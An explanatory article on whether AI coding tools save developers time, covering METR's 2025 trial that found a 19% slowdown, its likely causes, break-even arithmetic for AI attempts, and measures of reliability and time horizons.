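# When AI coding tools save developers time: reliability, latency, inference compute, prompting and fine-tuning

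## The 2025 trial that found a slowdown

AI coding tools use a large language model to write, change or explain computer code. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are roughly the length of a short word or part of one. The simplest tools complete the line a developer is typing. Others add a chat window, where the developer describes a change and gets code back. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that supplies the model's tools, its context and the loop it runs in.

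In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the literature and counted 187 markers of productivity or related outcomes, while a single study typically used five. They concluded that AI assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not yet allow a simple answer for every context. The relevant marker here is time. A speedup is the percentage by which task time falls when developers are allowed to use AI tools, compared with the same kind of task without them, and a slowdown is the percentage by which it rises.

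Most early experiments showed gains. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites a 56% speedup measured by Peng and colleagues and a 21% speedup measured by Paradis and colleagues, both on artificial tasks. Peng's participants wrote a very basic web server in JavaScript and could see the tests it had to pass. Little professional work looks like that, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. Researchers who studied real work reported that output rose by 14% to 51%, measured in lines of code, commits (recorded changes to the code) or proposed changes. These counts can rise without more work getting done, since a developer with an AI tool may write wordier code or split one change into three.

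Becker and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised controlled trial with the AI tools of February to June 2025. They wanted real tasks and a measure that AI could not inflate. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI. Later evidence suggests a speedup. METR (2026) reported on a repeat of the trial, and although the results were hard to interpret, it thought it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. In a November pilot, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with the newer model Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what eight hours with Opus 4.6 had produced.

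### How the trial worked

The 16 developers all contributed regularly to large open-source projects. The projects' repositories, which store the code and the history of every change, averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. They included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the developers had worked on their repositories for five years and made about 1,500 commits, so unlike newcomers, they had little need for a tool to explain the code.

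Fifty-one developers filled in an interest survey, and METR kept about 20 who had a long record of contributing to their repository and had time to take part. Several dropped out early for unrelated reasons. METR also stopped collecting work from three developers, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating. It paid participants $150 an hour.

Each developer listed issues, the open-source term for tasks such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, that they already wanted to work on. They were told to split larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. For each issue, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on that issue. If so, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Otherwise, they could not use generative AI but could still use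 ordinary web search.

This order is the main strength of the design. Because each issue existed before it was randomly assigned to a group, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting one issue into several afterwards. The forecasts also could not reflect which group an issue had been assigned to, so the researchers could use them as a fair measure of how hard each issue was.

The developer then did the work and submitted a pull request, a proposed code change that another contributor usually reviews. After making any corrections, the developer merged it into the project. To be accepted, code must work and meet the projects' strict standards for style, tests and documentation. Developers reported their active time before and after review, excluding days spent waiting for a reviewer.

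They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. For most of the AI work they used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent mode, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models were at or near the frontier in February and March 2025, when most of the work took place. Nearly all the developers (93%) had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor, so METR gave everyone a short live training session. Developers typically recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of the recordings by activity, at a resolution of about ten seconds.

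### The result

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI barred) − 1

A value of −50% would mean that AI halves the time, and +100% that it doubles it. They did not simply divide the two averages, because chance had given the AI group slightly harder issues: the developers' forecasts of time without AI averaged 116 minutes there, against 106 in the other group. The plain ratio of observed times comes out at a 34% slowdown, and part of that is due to the harder issues. To remove it the researchers fitted the equation

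log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it did not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The constants α and δ come from the fit, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient β measures the effect of AI after adjusting for difficulty, and S equals e^β − 1. The estimate was S = +19%, or a β of about 0.17. An issue that would take 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it.

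METR gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the slowdown, which narrowly excludes zero. The data are consistent with a slowdown that few developers would notice and with one that added more than a third to their time, so the existence of a slowdown is better established than its size.

Several checks still showed a slowdown. AI-allowed issues took longer across nearly the whole distribution, from quick tasks to slow ones, so a few extreme cases do not explain the average. On issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own time reports. When the study closed, 27 issues had not been through review, so the researchers had to fill in their post-review times. When they assumed an extra hour for every such issue in one group and none in the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

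The effect varied between developers. The researchers estimated that three quarters of them were slower with AI, but the individual estimates are rough because each developer had so few issues.

### What developers and experts expected

Before starting the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside forecasters were further off, with 34 economics experts predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine learning experts predicting 38%, even though METR had told them about the trial's design, the repositories and the developers' experience with AI.

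The developers' forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for AI-allowed issues and 0.59 for the rest, so they knew roughly which jobs were long. They also had some sense of where AI would help most. The slowdown disappeared on issues where they predicted a saving of a third or more, and it grew as the predicted saving shrank. But they overestimated the overall saving, and using the tools during the trial barely corrected this. A developer's impression of having saved time is therefore weak evidence that any time was saved.

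One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, doubted that the study was as clean as it looked, but found it quite plausible that developers using early-2025 models had been slower while believing they were faster. The participant worried about the broader claims that readers would base on the result.

### The candidate causes

Random assignment can show that AI lengthened the tasks, but not why. To look for reasons, Becker and colleagues first listed 20 features of the setting or the experiment that might have contributed. A revision of the paper added one more, that enthusiastic AI users may have stayed away from a study that would deny them AI on half their tasks. The researchers sorted the list using surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between subsets of the data.

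| Verdict | Candidate causes |
|---|---|
| Probably contributed (5) | Over-optimism about AI; high familiarity with the repository; large and complex repositories; low AI reliability; unstated project knowledge |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; AI widening the scope of tasks; order in which developers did the tasks; bias in recruitment; trading speed for ease; low-quality first pull requests; below-average skill with AI tools; latency; suboptimal elicitation |
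| Probably did not contribute (6) | Unfamiliar code editor; cheating or under-use of AI; unfinished issues; choice of time measure; choice of statistical method; use of outdated models |

Over-optimism belongs on the list because developers who believed AI was saving them time had no reason to stop using it. AI was optional even on the tasks randomly assigned to allow it. Developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped, and the time lost should then have stayed near zero.

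Familiarity with the work reduces the benefit of AI by making the developer faster without it. The slowdown was larger on issues where the developer had done similar work before, and on those where they needed little documentation. A developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) for the first time estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a specialised part of a codebase, said that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me" in that part.

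Much of what such a maintainer knows isn't written in any file. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual case of backwards compatibility. Developers also knew what data would pass through the code, but found it hard to give the model that information in a prompt. Others said the AI behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong place. The size of the repositories added to these problems. On one large restructuring job, the developer felt the AI had introduced as many errors as it had fixed.

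The evidence for low reliability is more direct. Reliability means how often, and how consistently, a model's output is usable for the work at hand. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions that Cursor generated, and the rejected ones still took time because somebody had usually read, tested or tried to repair them first. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then reverted everything and wrote the code by hand. Accepted code needed work too. On the recorded issues where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

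The effect of latency, the time between a request and a result the developer can act on, was unclear. Some developers complained of waiting a couple of minutes for larger changes, while one said no wait had exceeded about 20 seconds. Waiting took up about 4% of the recorded time.

Elicitation was just as hard to judge. It covers everything done to get better work from a given model, from the wording of a prompt to the scaffold around it. The developers used Cursor's agent in 55% of the AI-allowed issues and its chat in 48%, so they did use its better features. But in ordinary use of Cursor at the time, models generated no more than a few thousand tokens, and other research had shown that models often do better when they generate more. The earlier experiments that found speedups had also used few tokens, though, so low token use alone cannot explain why METR's result differs from theirs.

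The trial has little data on whether inexperience with the tools caused the slowdown, which may be the first explanation critics offer. The slowdown was similar for developers with and without earlier experience of Cursor, and it did not shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours had a speedup of roughly 25%. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that they had under-reported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and adding their issues to the over-50-hours group reduced its speedup to about zero. Two developers are too few to show whether hundreds of hours of practice would help.

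Some of the other unclear causes would change how to interpret the 19% slowdown. Developers may have spent the extra time doing more work on each issue when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with it, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16), and the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the others. Some may also have accepted slower work because it felt easier. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests that they benefited from it in some way, even if it didn't save them time.

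The researchers had stronger evidence against six possible causes. Developers who used comparable editors in both conditions still slowed down by 24%. Recordings of 54 issues where AI was barred showed three cases of cheating, at least one apparently accidental. Developers who finished every assigned issue slowed down by 21%, close to the figure for the whole group.

Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single piece of this analysis, because 246 issues are too few to compare many subgroups reliably. One of the researchers wrote, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, that readers of a surprising result are tempted to pick the one factor that resonates with them, when several probably acted together.

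### The conditions for a speedup

The list also suggests where the slowdown might not apply, since not all developers work with familiar code or in huge, mature repositories. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in code the developer does not know. They do not claim that their developers represent the majority of software work.

The researchers expect that AI systems could speed up the developers in the trial, on the same repositories, if the systems had higher reliability, lower latency or better elicitation. Their three examples of better elicitation are more inference compute, more skilled prompting and scaffolding, and fine-tuning on the repository. Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. A tool might use more of it by running many attempts at a task in parallel and having a second model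 pick the most promising. Fine-tuning on the repository means training an existing model further on that project's own code and history.

The trial tested none of these changes. The coin flip determined only whether a developer could use AI, and all the developers used much the same generation of tools. No group had a faster model, a better scaffold or a model fine-tuned on its repository. The statement is therefore an informed expectation, and some parts of it have more support than others. Higher reliability would address a probable cause of the slowdown, while lower latency would address a factor whose effect the researchers could not determine. The case for better prompts and fine-tuning is somewhat stronger than the "unclear" verdict on elicitation suggests, because both can give a model the unstated project knowledge it lacked. Developers would still know their own code well, so even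 a better tool would have to improve on the speed at which they already work without it.

In preliminary tests, Becker and colleagues let agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on issues from several of the same repositories. The agents often got the core function right, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's formatting rules. In a repository with strict review, somebody has to fix these problems before the change can be merged.

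The changes can also conflict. A model that generates more tokens before answering may be more reliable, but the developer may have to wait longer. Becker and colleagues expect this kind of trade-off and think the best balance plausibly depends on the type of work and how people fit the tool into it.

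## Calculating when assistance pays

A developer can estimate whether AI will save time on a task from four quantities. Three of them are times, given here in minutes:

- H is the time the task would take by hand.
- c is the cost of one AI attempt. It includes writing the prompt, attended waiting (waiting during which the developer does no other useful work) and reviewing the result.
- r is the time needed to repair a result that the developer keeps.

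The fourth, p, is the usable rate: the share of AI attempts that the developer keeps, with or without repairs.

Suppose the developer tries AI once and starts again by hand if the attempt fails. They pay c either way. With probability p they also pay r, and with probability 1 − p they pay H. The expected time is

T = c + p·r + (1 − p)·H

AI saves time when T is less than H, which gives the break-even condition

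p > c / (H − r)

The denominator is the time a usable result saves, before subtracting the time spent on the attempt. If repairing the result takes as long as writing the code by hand, that saving is zero, and the tool can't save time however often its results are usable.

The table works through three invented cases, with all times in minutes.

| Case | H | c | r | Break-even p | T if p = 50% | T if p = 100% |
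|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap attempt | 60 | 15 | 10 | 30% | 50 | 25 |
| Costly attempt | 60 | 25 | 30 | 83% | 70 | 55 |
| Expert | 30 | 15 | 10 | 75% | 35 | 25 |

When attempts are quick, AI saves time if more than one in three succeeds. When prompting, review and repair take longer, more than five in six must succeed. The expert spends as long on each attempt as the developer with quick attempts, but could finish the task by hand in half the time that developer would need. A tool with a usable rate of 50% therefore makes that developer 17% faster and the expert 17% slower. The tool has to succeed more often when developers know the code well, which fits the larger slowdown that Becker and colleagues found on familiar work.

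*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on short tasks that were not specifically about coding. AI assistance saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on easy ones.

However, unfamiliar code is harder to check. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), an economic model of coding agents, treats the effort of verification as dependent on the developer's general ability and skill in the programming language. A newcomer might need 90 minutes to do a task by hand, 40 for an AI attempt and 20 for repairs. The break-even rate would then be 57%, below the expert's 75% but well above the 30% for quick attempts.

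The formula also helps identify which improvement saves the most time. Taking a minute off c saves a minute on every task, while taking a minute off r saves only p minutes on average. Raising p by one percentage point saves (H − r)/100 minutes, which is 30 seconds in the case where attempts take little time and 12 seconds for the expert. At a usable rate of 50%, the expert loses five minutes per task. Either cutting the time spent on each attempt from 15 minutes to 10 or raising the usable rate to 75% would eliminate that loss.

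### Estimating the terms

Many developers already make a rough version of this comparison. In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% said they worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. The survey also found that 51% worked without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, benefits that a calculation of time saved doesn't include.

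Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a threshold of the same form for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code when a programmer pauses while typing. They concluded that Copilot should not show a suggestion if the programmer's probability of accepting it is below

(verification time + latency) / (writing time after rejecting − editing time after accepting)

Prompting does not appear, because Copilot offers its suggestions unasked. Latency counts only if the programmer is actually waiting for one.

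The times in this formula proved hard to predict. The researchers' best model for predicting verification time from the code and the suggestion explained only 13% of the variation (R² = 0.13), so they used the probability of acceptance alone. In logged data from 535 programmers, this method would have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, about 95% of which the programmers would have rejected. A developer using the break-even formula can also expect rough inputs, so checking whether the answer changes when c or r is somewhat higher is useful.

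Tool logs can understate c. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own Copilot sessions and label their activities. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it, for example so they could read it with code highlighting. Including such activities nearly doubled the estimated time spent dealing with suggestions.

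Agents create a different problem for measuring c. Some developers told METR they had trouble reporting their time because they often worked on an unrelated task while the agent ran. The calculation should include only the part of that wait the developer spent attending to the agent.

An acceptance rate, such as the figure of under 44% from the 2025 trial, also differs from p. One issue could involve many suggestions, so the rate does not give the share of issues on which an AI attempt was worth keeping.

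In *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, the computer scientist Daniel Berry makes the most pessimistic assumption about repair, that correcting code takes about ten times as long as writing it correctly in the first place. If half of an AI-generated program needs correcting, repairs would take five times as long as writing the whole program by hand. With r at five times H, AI could not save time, whatever the usable rate. Berry hypothesises these figures rather than measuring them, and they apply to a developer who insists on repairing the code. A developer who recognises in time that repairs will take longer than H can discard the code and lose only c.

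### Failed attempts and retries

The basic formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change how long the task takes by hand. But the developer may have to undo edits, or may have learned something useful about the problem. If a failure adds e minutes to the remaining work, with e negative when it saves time, the condition becomes p > (c + e)/(H − r + e). In the cheap case, ten minutes of extra work after a failure raise the break-even rate from 30% to 42%, and learning that saves ten minutes lowers it to about 13%.

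A developer may also prompt again instead of giving up. If every attempt has the same cost and the same chance of success, the expected time with up to n attempts is

Tₙ = H + [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] · (c/p + r − H)

The square bracket is the chance that at least one attempt is usable. Retries save time if and only if p exceeds c/(H − r), which makes the round bracket negative. Under these assumptions, retries enlarge the saving or loss from a single attempt. In the quicker case with a usable rate of 50%, a second attempt lowers the expected time from 50 minutes to 45, and unlimited attempts lower it to 40. In the slower case, a second attempt raises the expected time from 70 minutes to 75, and further attempts raise it towards 80.

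Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) made this calculation with measured inputs in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. The experts needed 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing a model's work took 109. The researchers assumed that an acceptable result needs no repair and that a failed one means doing the whole task by hand, so using a model saves time only if it succeeds more than roughly 27% of the time. GPT-4o's work beat the expert's only 12.5% of the time, so an expert would work at 0.87 times their normal speed if they tried it once and 0.46 times if they kept retrying. GPT-5's work won 39% of the time, and the expert's speed would be 1.12 times normal with one try and 1.39 times with retries.

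Real attempts are not identical. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the success rate probably rises after each try, because the expert adjusts the prompt, and that review gets quicker with familiarity. But a failure may be a sign that the task is beyond the model, which makes another failure more likely. The time already spent is lost either way, so the developer should compare the chance of success on the next attempt with the time it would take. If p has dropped to 20% in the case where attempts take little time, the developer should write the code by hand.

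*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who combine prompting with manual correction. They send the agent a follow-up prompt when it lacked information, and they correct the code themselves when the fix is simple or they expect more prompting to be inefficient.

### Undetected faults and the cost of checking

The calculation so far leaves out faults in the results the developer keeps. If AI-assisted work contains u more undetected faults per task than work by hand, and each takes k minutes to deal with later, the expected time per task with AI rises by u·k minutes. Somebody else may spend those minutes, so the developer's time log may not include them.

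Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, divides the minutes saved per task by the extra faults per task to find how much time each fault can take up before the tool stops saving time. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra faults per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each fault takes up less than 600 minutes. In the cheap case with a usable rate of 50%, the tool saves ten minutes per task. One extra fault in every 20 tasks would cancel that saving if each fault took up 200 minutes.

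Developers can reduce u by checking more carefully, but this adds to c. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an existing fault within V minutes of checking is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. Each extra minute of checking is less likely to reveal a fault than the one before, so developers should stop when another minute is expected to save less time than it takes.

In this example, κ is 5 minutes, and a fault takes 10 minutes to repair if the worker finds it and 600 if they don't. Checking is then worthwhile only if q, the share of drafts with a fault, is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time is κ·ln(q/0.0085), which is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are faulty and less than one minute when 1% are.

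Over this whole range, the share of finished work with an undetected fault stays at 0.85%, because the worker checks better drafts less. A better model makes the work faster but not more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold. This assumes the worker knows the error rate. A worker who believes the drafts are ten times more accurate than they are can appear to save about 12 minutes per task while losing 33.5 minutes overall, once the extra faults are counted.

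Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers checking short financial briefs. When the true error rate was 30% but the reviewers were told it was 3%, they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they were told the correct rate. The experiment did not involve people or code. The logarithmic rule also depends on the assumed detection curve, although in the model over-trust never increases checking or reduces faults, whatever the curve.

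In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026), Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also let the worker choose how carefully to check, but their main model assumes that a worker who finds an error must redo the task by hand. Without an easier way to fix errors, small differences in checking ability can abruptly change the best choice. One worker should delegate and check, while another who is almost as good at checking should do the work by hand or delegate without checking. The paper also distinguishes the worker's interests from the employer's, since a worker who doesn't bear all the consequences of a fault may check less than the employer wants, even when judging the odds correctly.

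Neither model covers how checking grows with the size of a task. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, assumes that the effort of specifying, dividing, checking and correcting the work grows in proportion to its size. Better agents lower the effort per unit of work, but a task twice as large still takes about twice the effort. If H, c and r all grow in proportion, the break-even rate is the same for large tasks as for small ones. A larger task may still be a worse candidate for AI, because p may be lower.

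Liang accepts that automated tests or formal verification could stop checking time from depending on size. But it seems to have depended on size in the 2025 trial, where 75% of developers reported reading every line of AI-generated code. Even a perfect model cannot bring the task time below c. Lijo calculates that 109 minutes of review limit the expert to 3.7 times their normal speed on the GDPval tasks, although GPT-5 alone produced its output about 90 times faster than the expert.

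### Where each change would help

The five changes that Becker and colleagues thought could produce a speedup affect different terms, and most have a possible cost.

| Change | Intended effect | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable models | Higher p, lower r, fewer undetected faults | More undetected faults if developers trust the model too much |
| Lower latency | Less attended waiting in c | Lower p if the faster model is weaker |
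| More inference compute | Higher p | More waiting in c, and more review if the developer compares several results |
| Better prompts and scaffolds | Higher p, lower r | More prompting time in c |
| Fine-tuning on the repository | Higher p, lower r | Preparation time, spread over many tasks |

None of them changes H, so the bar stays higher for a developer who is already fast by hand.

### Removing waiting and review from the 2025 result

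Similar arithmetic suggests how much a single improvement could have helped the developers in the 2025 trial. An issue that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with AI allowed. Based on 44 labelled recordings, developers spent about 5 of those 119 minutes (4%) waiting for AI output and 11 (9%) reviewing and cleaning it up.

The table shows the slowdown that would remain if those minutes were removed and nothing else changed. It also shows the result when starting from a 24% slowdown, which Lijo obtained from the same data by comparing average times after adjusting for difficulty. METR's 19% comes from averaging on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to very long issues.

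| Time removed | Time relative to work by hand, from 1.19 | From 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| All waiting (4%) | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| All review and clean-up (9%) | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Both (13%) | 1.04 | 1.08 |

On these figures, even both savings together would not have produced a speedup. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI allowed, so breaking even would have required cutting about 16% of that time. If the true slowdown was only 2%, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, removing the waiting alone would have been enough.

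The rest of the saving would have to come from elsewhere, such as prompting, idle time and abandoned attempts. The recordings show somewhat more idle time when AI was allowed. One developer reported spending time on Twitter while waiting for output, so latency may have taken more time than the 4% labelled as waiting. Abandoned attempts could also matter a good deal. One developer lost an hour this way, and if that happened on one issue in 17, the average loss would be about 3.5 minutes per issue. That equals the whole gap left after removing waiting and review from the 119 minutes, although the recordings would already have counted some of the lost hour as waiting or review.

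This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because the 44 recordings cover only about a third of the issues where AI was allowed, and changing one term would alter the others. For example, developers who stopped reviewing AI code would probably have more to fix later. In the trial, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on fixes after another contributor's review when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. A more reliable model might save more time than the table shows, because it could reduce prompting, clean-up and abandoned attempts all at once.

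## Reliability: measuring how much output is usable

A more reliable model can raise the usable rate, shorten repairs and let fewer faults through. These effects need separate measurements because a model can improve on one and not the others. For example, its code might pass the tests more often but still need just as much tidying.

In the 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, participants rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of the developers often made major changes to the generated code. These figures describe the tools of early 2025 and are weak evidence about current models.

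One participant was the sole active maintainer of jsdom, a project that reimplements most of a web browser in JavaScript. This developer completed 19 tasks, nine with AI allowed. Some involved writing many similar tests. Files in the same folders showed the project's conventions, but the agent repeatedly failed to follow them. It left out links to the bugs that the tests covered, and it invented new things to test instead of reproducing the reported problem. After the developer revised the prompt several times, the agent would produce three or four tests in a row that needed no correction. Then its output would go badly wrong, perhaps because the session had grown too long, and the developer had to start again with the same prompt.

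One batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes, though the developer had forecast one hour. That overrun proves little alone, since the developer's forecasts were sometimes too long and sometimes too short, both with and without AI. The uneven quality is more informative, because anyone who had measured reliability during a good run would have put it close to 100%.

The models also did badly at turning web specifications into code, even though the specifications are already written almost like programs. They tended to rely on outdated versions of the specifications from their training data. One model repeatedly added a constant that was not in the specification, with a made-up value. The maintainer found some of the AI-assisted work more engaging, but did not think it was faster.

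### Keeping a record of attempts

To estimate the usable rate, developers need a log of their attempts on whole tasks, including the attempts they gave up on. If they log only the tasks that looked suitable for AI, they will probably overestimate the rate for the rest. They can avoid this by taking tasks in the order they arrive and deciding to log each one before trying it.

Each log entry needs an outcome (merged unchanged, merged after repairs or discarded) and the minutes spent on prompting, attended waiting, review and repair. Suppose a developer logs 40 attempts, merges 14 unchanged, merges 12 after repairs and discards 14. The usable rate p is 26/40, or 65%. If the 12 repairs took 260 minutes altogether, the average repair time r is 10 minutes, averaged over all 26 merged results.

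With forty attempts, the 95% confidence interval for p is wide, from about 50% to 78%. The whole interval is above the 30% break-even rate in the earlier example with quick attempts, but it includes the 75% that the expert needed, so we can't tell whether the tool reaches that rate. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many attempts.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents at OpenAI succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. A team that did equal amounts of both would measure a success rate of 52%, far from the rate for either kind of work. The team can see where to use the tool by grouping its log by type of task, although each group then needs enough entries.

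Measuring consistency requires running the same task several times from the same version of the code. METR runs each of its benchmark tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. But it succeeded on every run for about a third of those tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

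This pattern makes retries much less attractive than the average suggests. If GPT-5 has an even chance of solving each task in the mixed group, then a task it has failed once is twice as likely to be one it never solves as one from the mixed group. A second attempt therefore has only about a 17% chance of succeeding, compared with 50% if attempts were independent. Even when attempts are quick, 17% is well below the 30% needed to break even.

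The log should stay open after the merge. When somebody later fixes a fault, the developer can trace it to the change that introduced it and add the time spent dealing with it. Work done by hand should be logged in the same way over the same period, because the calculation depends on the extra faults that come with AI. A comparison after one week would miss most of the faults that only appear in use.

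### Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer

Output may count as usable if it passes its tests, if it is good enough for a maintainer to merge, or if it is so likely to be right that nobody needs to read it. Benchmark scores usually measure only whether it passes tests. Developers have to base the decision to leave code unread on the record of many earlier results, because reading a change to check it takes the time they were trying to save.

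In March, METR (2026) compared test results with maintainers' judgments on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The benchmark's automated grader runs a set of tests on each proposed fix. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-generated pull requests covering 95 issues. Five models wrote the code, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

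The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so some of the disagreement comes from the reviewers rather than the code. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. After the correction, maintainers' merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. A developer who keeps a log can run a similar check by having a colleague judge some human changes alongside the AI ones, without telling the colleague which are which.

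The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. They rejected others for breaking other code or failing to fix the issue, even though these changes had passed the tests. Maintainers accepted Claude 4 Opus's changes only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. Bad style is usually quicker to fix than a broken function, so a newer model can save repair time even when its merge rate barely improves.

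METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models, but the agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so the results do not show a permanent limit on what the models can do. The newest models in the study are from 2025, and METR found only weak evidence that the gap was widening.

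The human versions of these changes were small, averaging about 17 lines. METR had earlier tested one model on 18 much harder tasks, where the human versions averaged more than 500 lines. The model performed substantially worse under the broader code review by METR's own staff than it did on the tests. Neither comparison gives a conversion factor that a team could apply to its own work, but both suggest that a benchmark score overestimates p.

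Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI notes that the tests in open-source pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. This seems to have mattered little in METR's sample. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the grader, they found a wrongly rejected change for only one of 27 issues.

### Time horizons

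The chance of success also depends on the length of the task, which METR expresses as a time horizon. METR measures how long human experts take to do each task, then fits a curve that predicts how often a model succeeds as the human time increases. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the model is predicted to succeed 50% and 80% of the time. Because the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, the agent usually runs for much less time than the horizon.

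In the standard fit, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted on release, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These give a b of about 0.8. On the same curve, the horizon would be about nine minutes at 90% reliability and about half a minute at 99%.

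METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure therefore only illustrates how much shorter tasks may have to be before a developer can expect an AI tool to complete them almost every time.

The 80% horizon is usually more useful than the 50% horizon for working out whether AI saves time. In the earlier examples, the expert needed a usable rate of 75%, and the developer whose attempts took a lot of time needed 83%. Both would lose time on tasks at the model's 50% horizon. The two horizons can also differ greatly. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 3 minutes.

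Even the 80% figure can make a tool look more useful than it is. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times also come from skilled people who are new to the task, like a freelance contractor. A maintainer might do a similar job in half the time, which would raise the share of output that must be usable to break even.

The exact values are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. After METR corrected an error in its fit in March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual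 difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement in a model could therefore move its time horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, while going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder. Developers also can't infer much from a task's length, within the 2 to 30 minute range, about whether a model will complete it.

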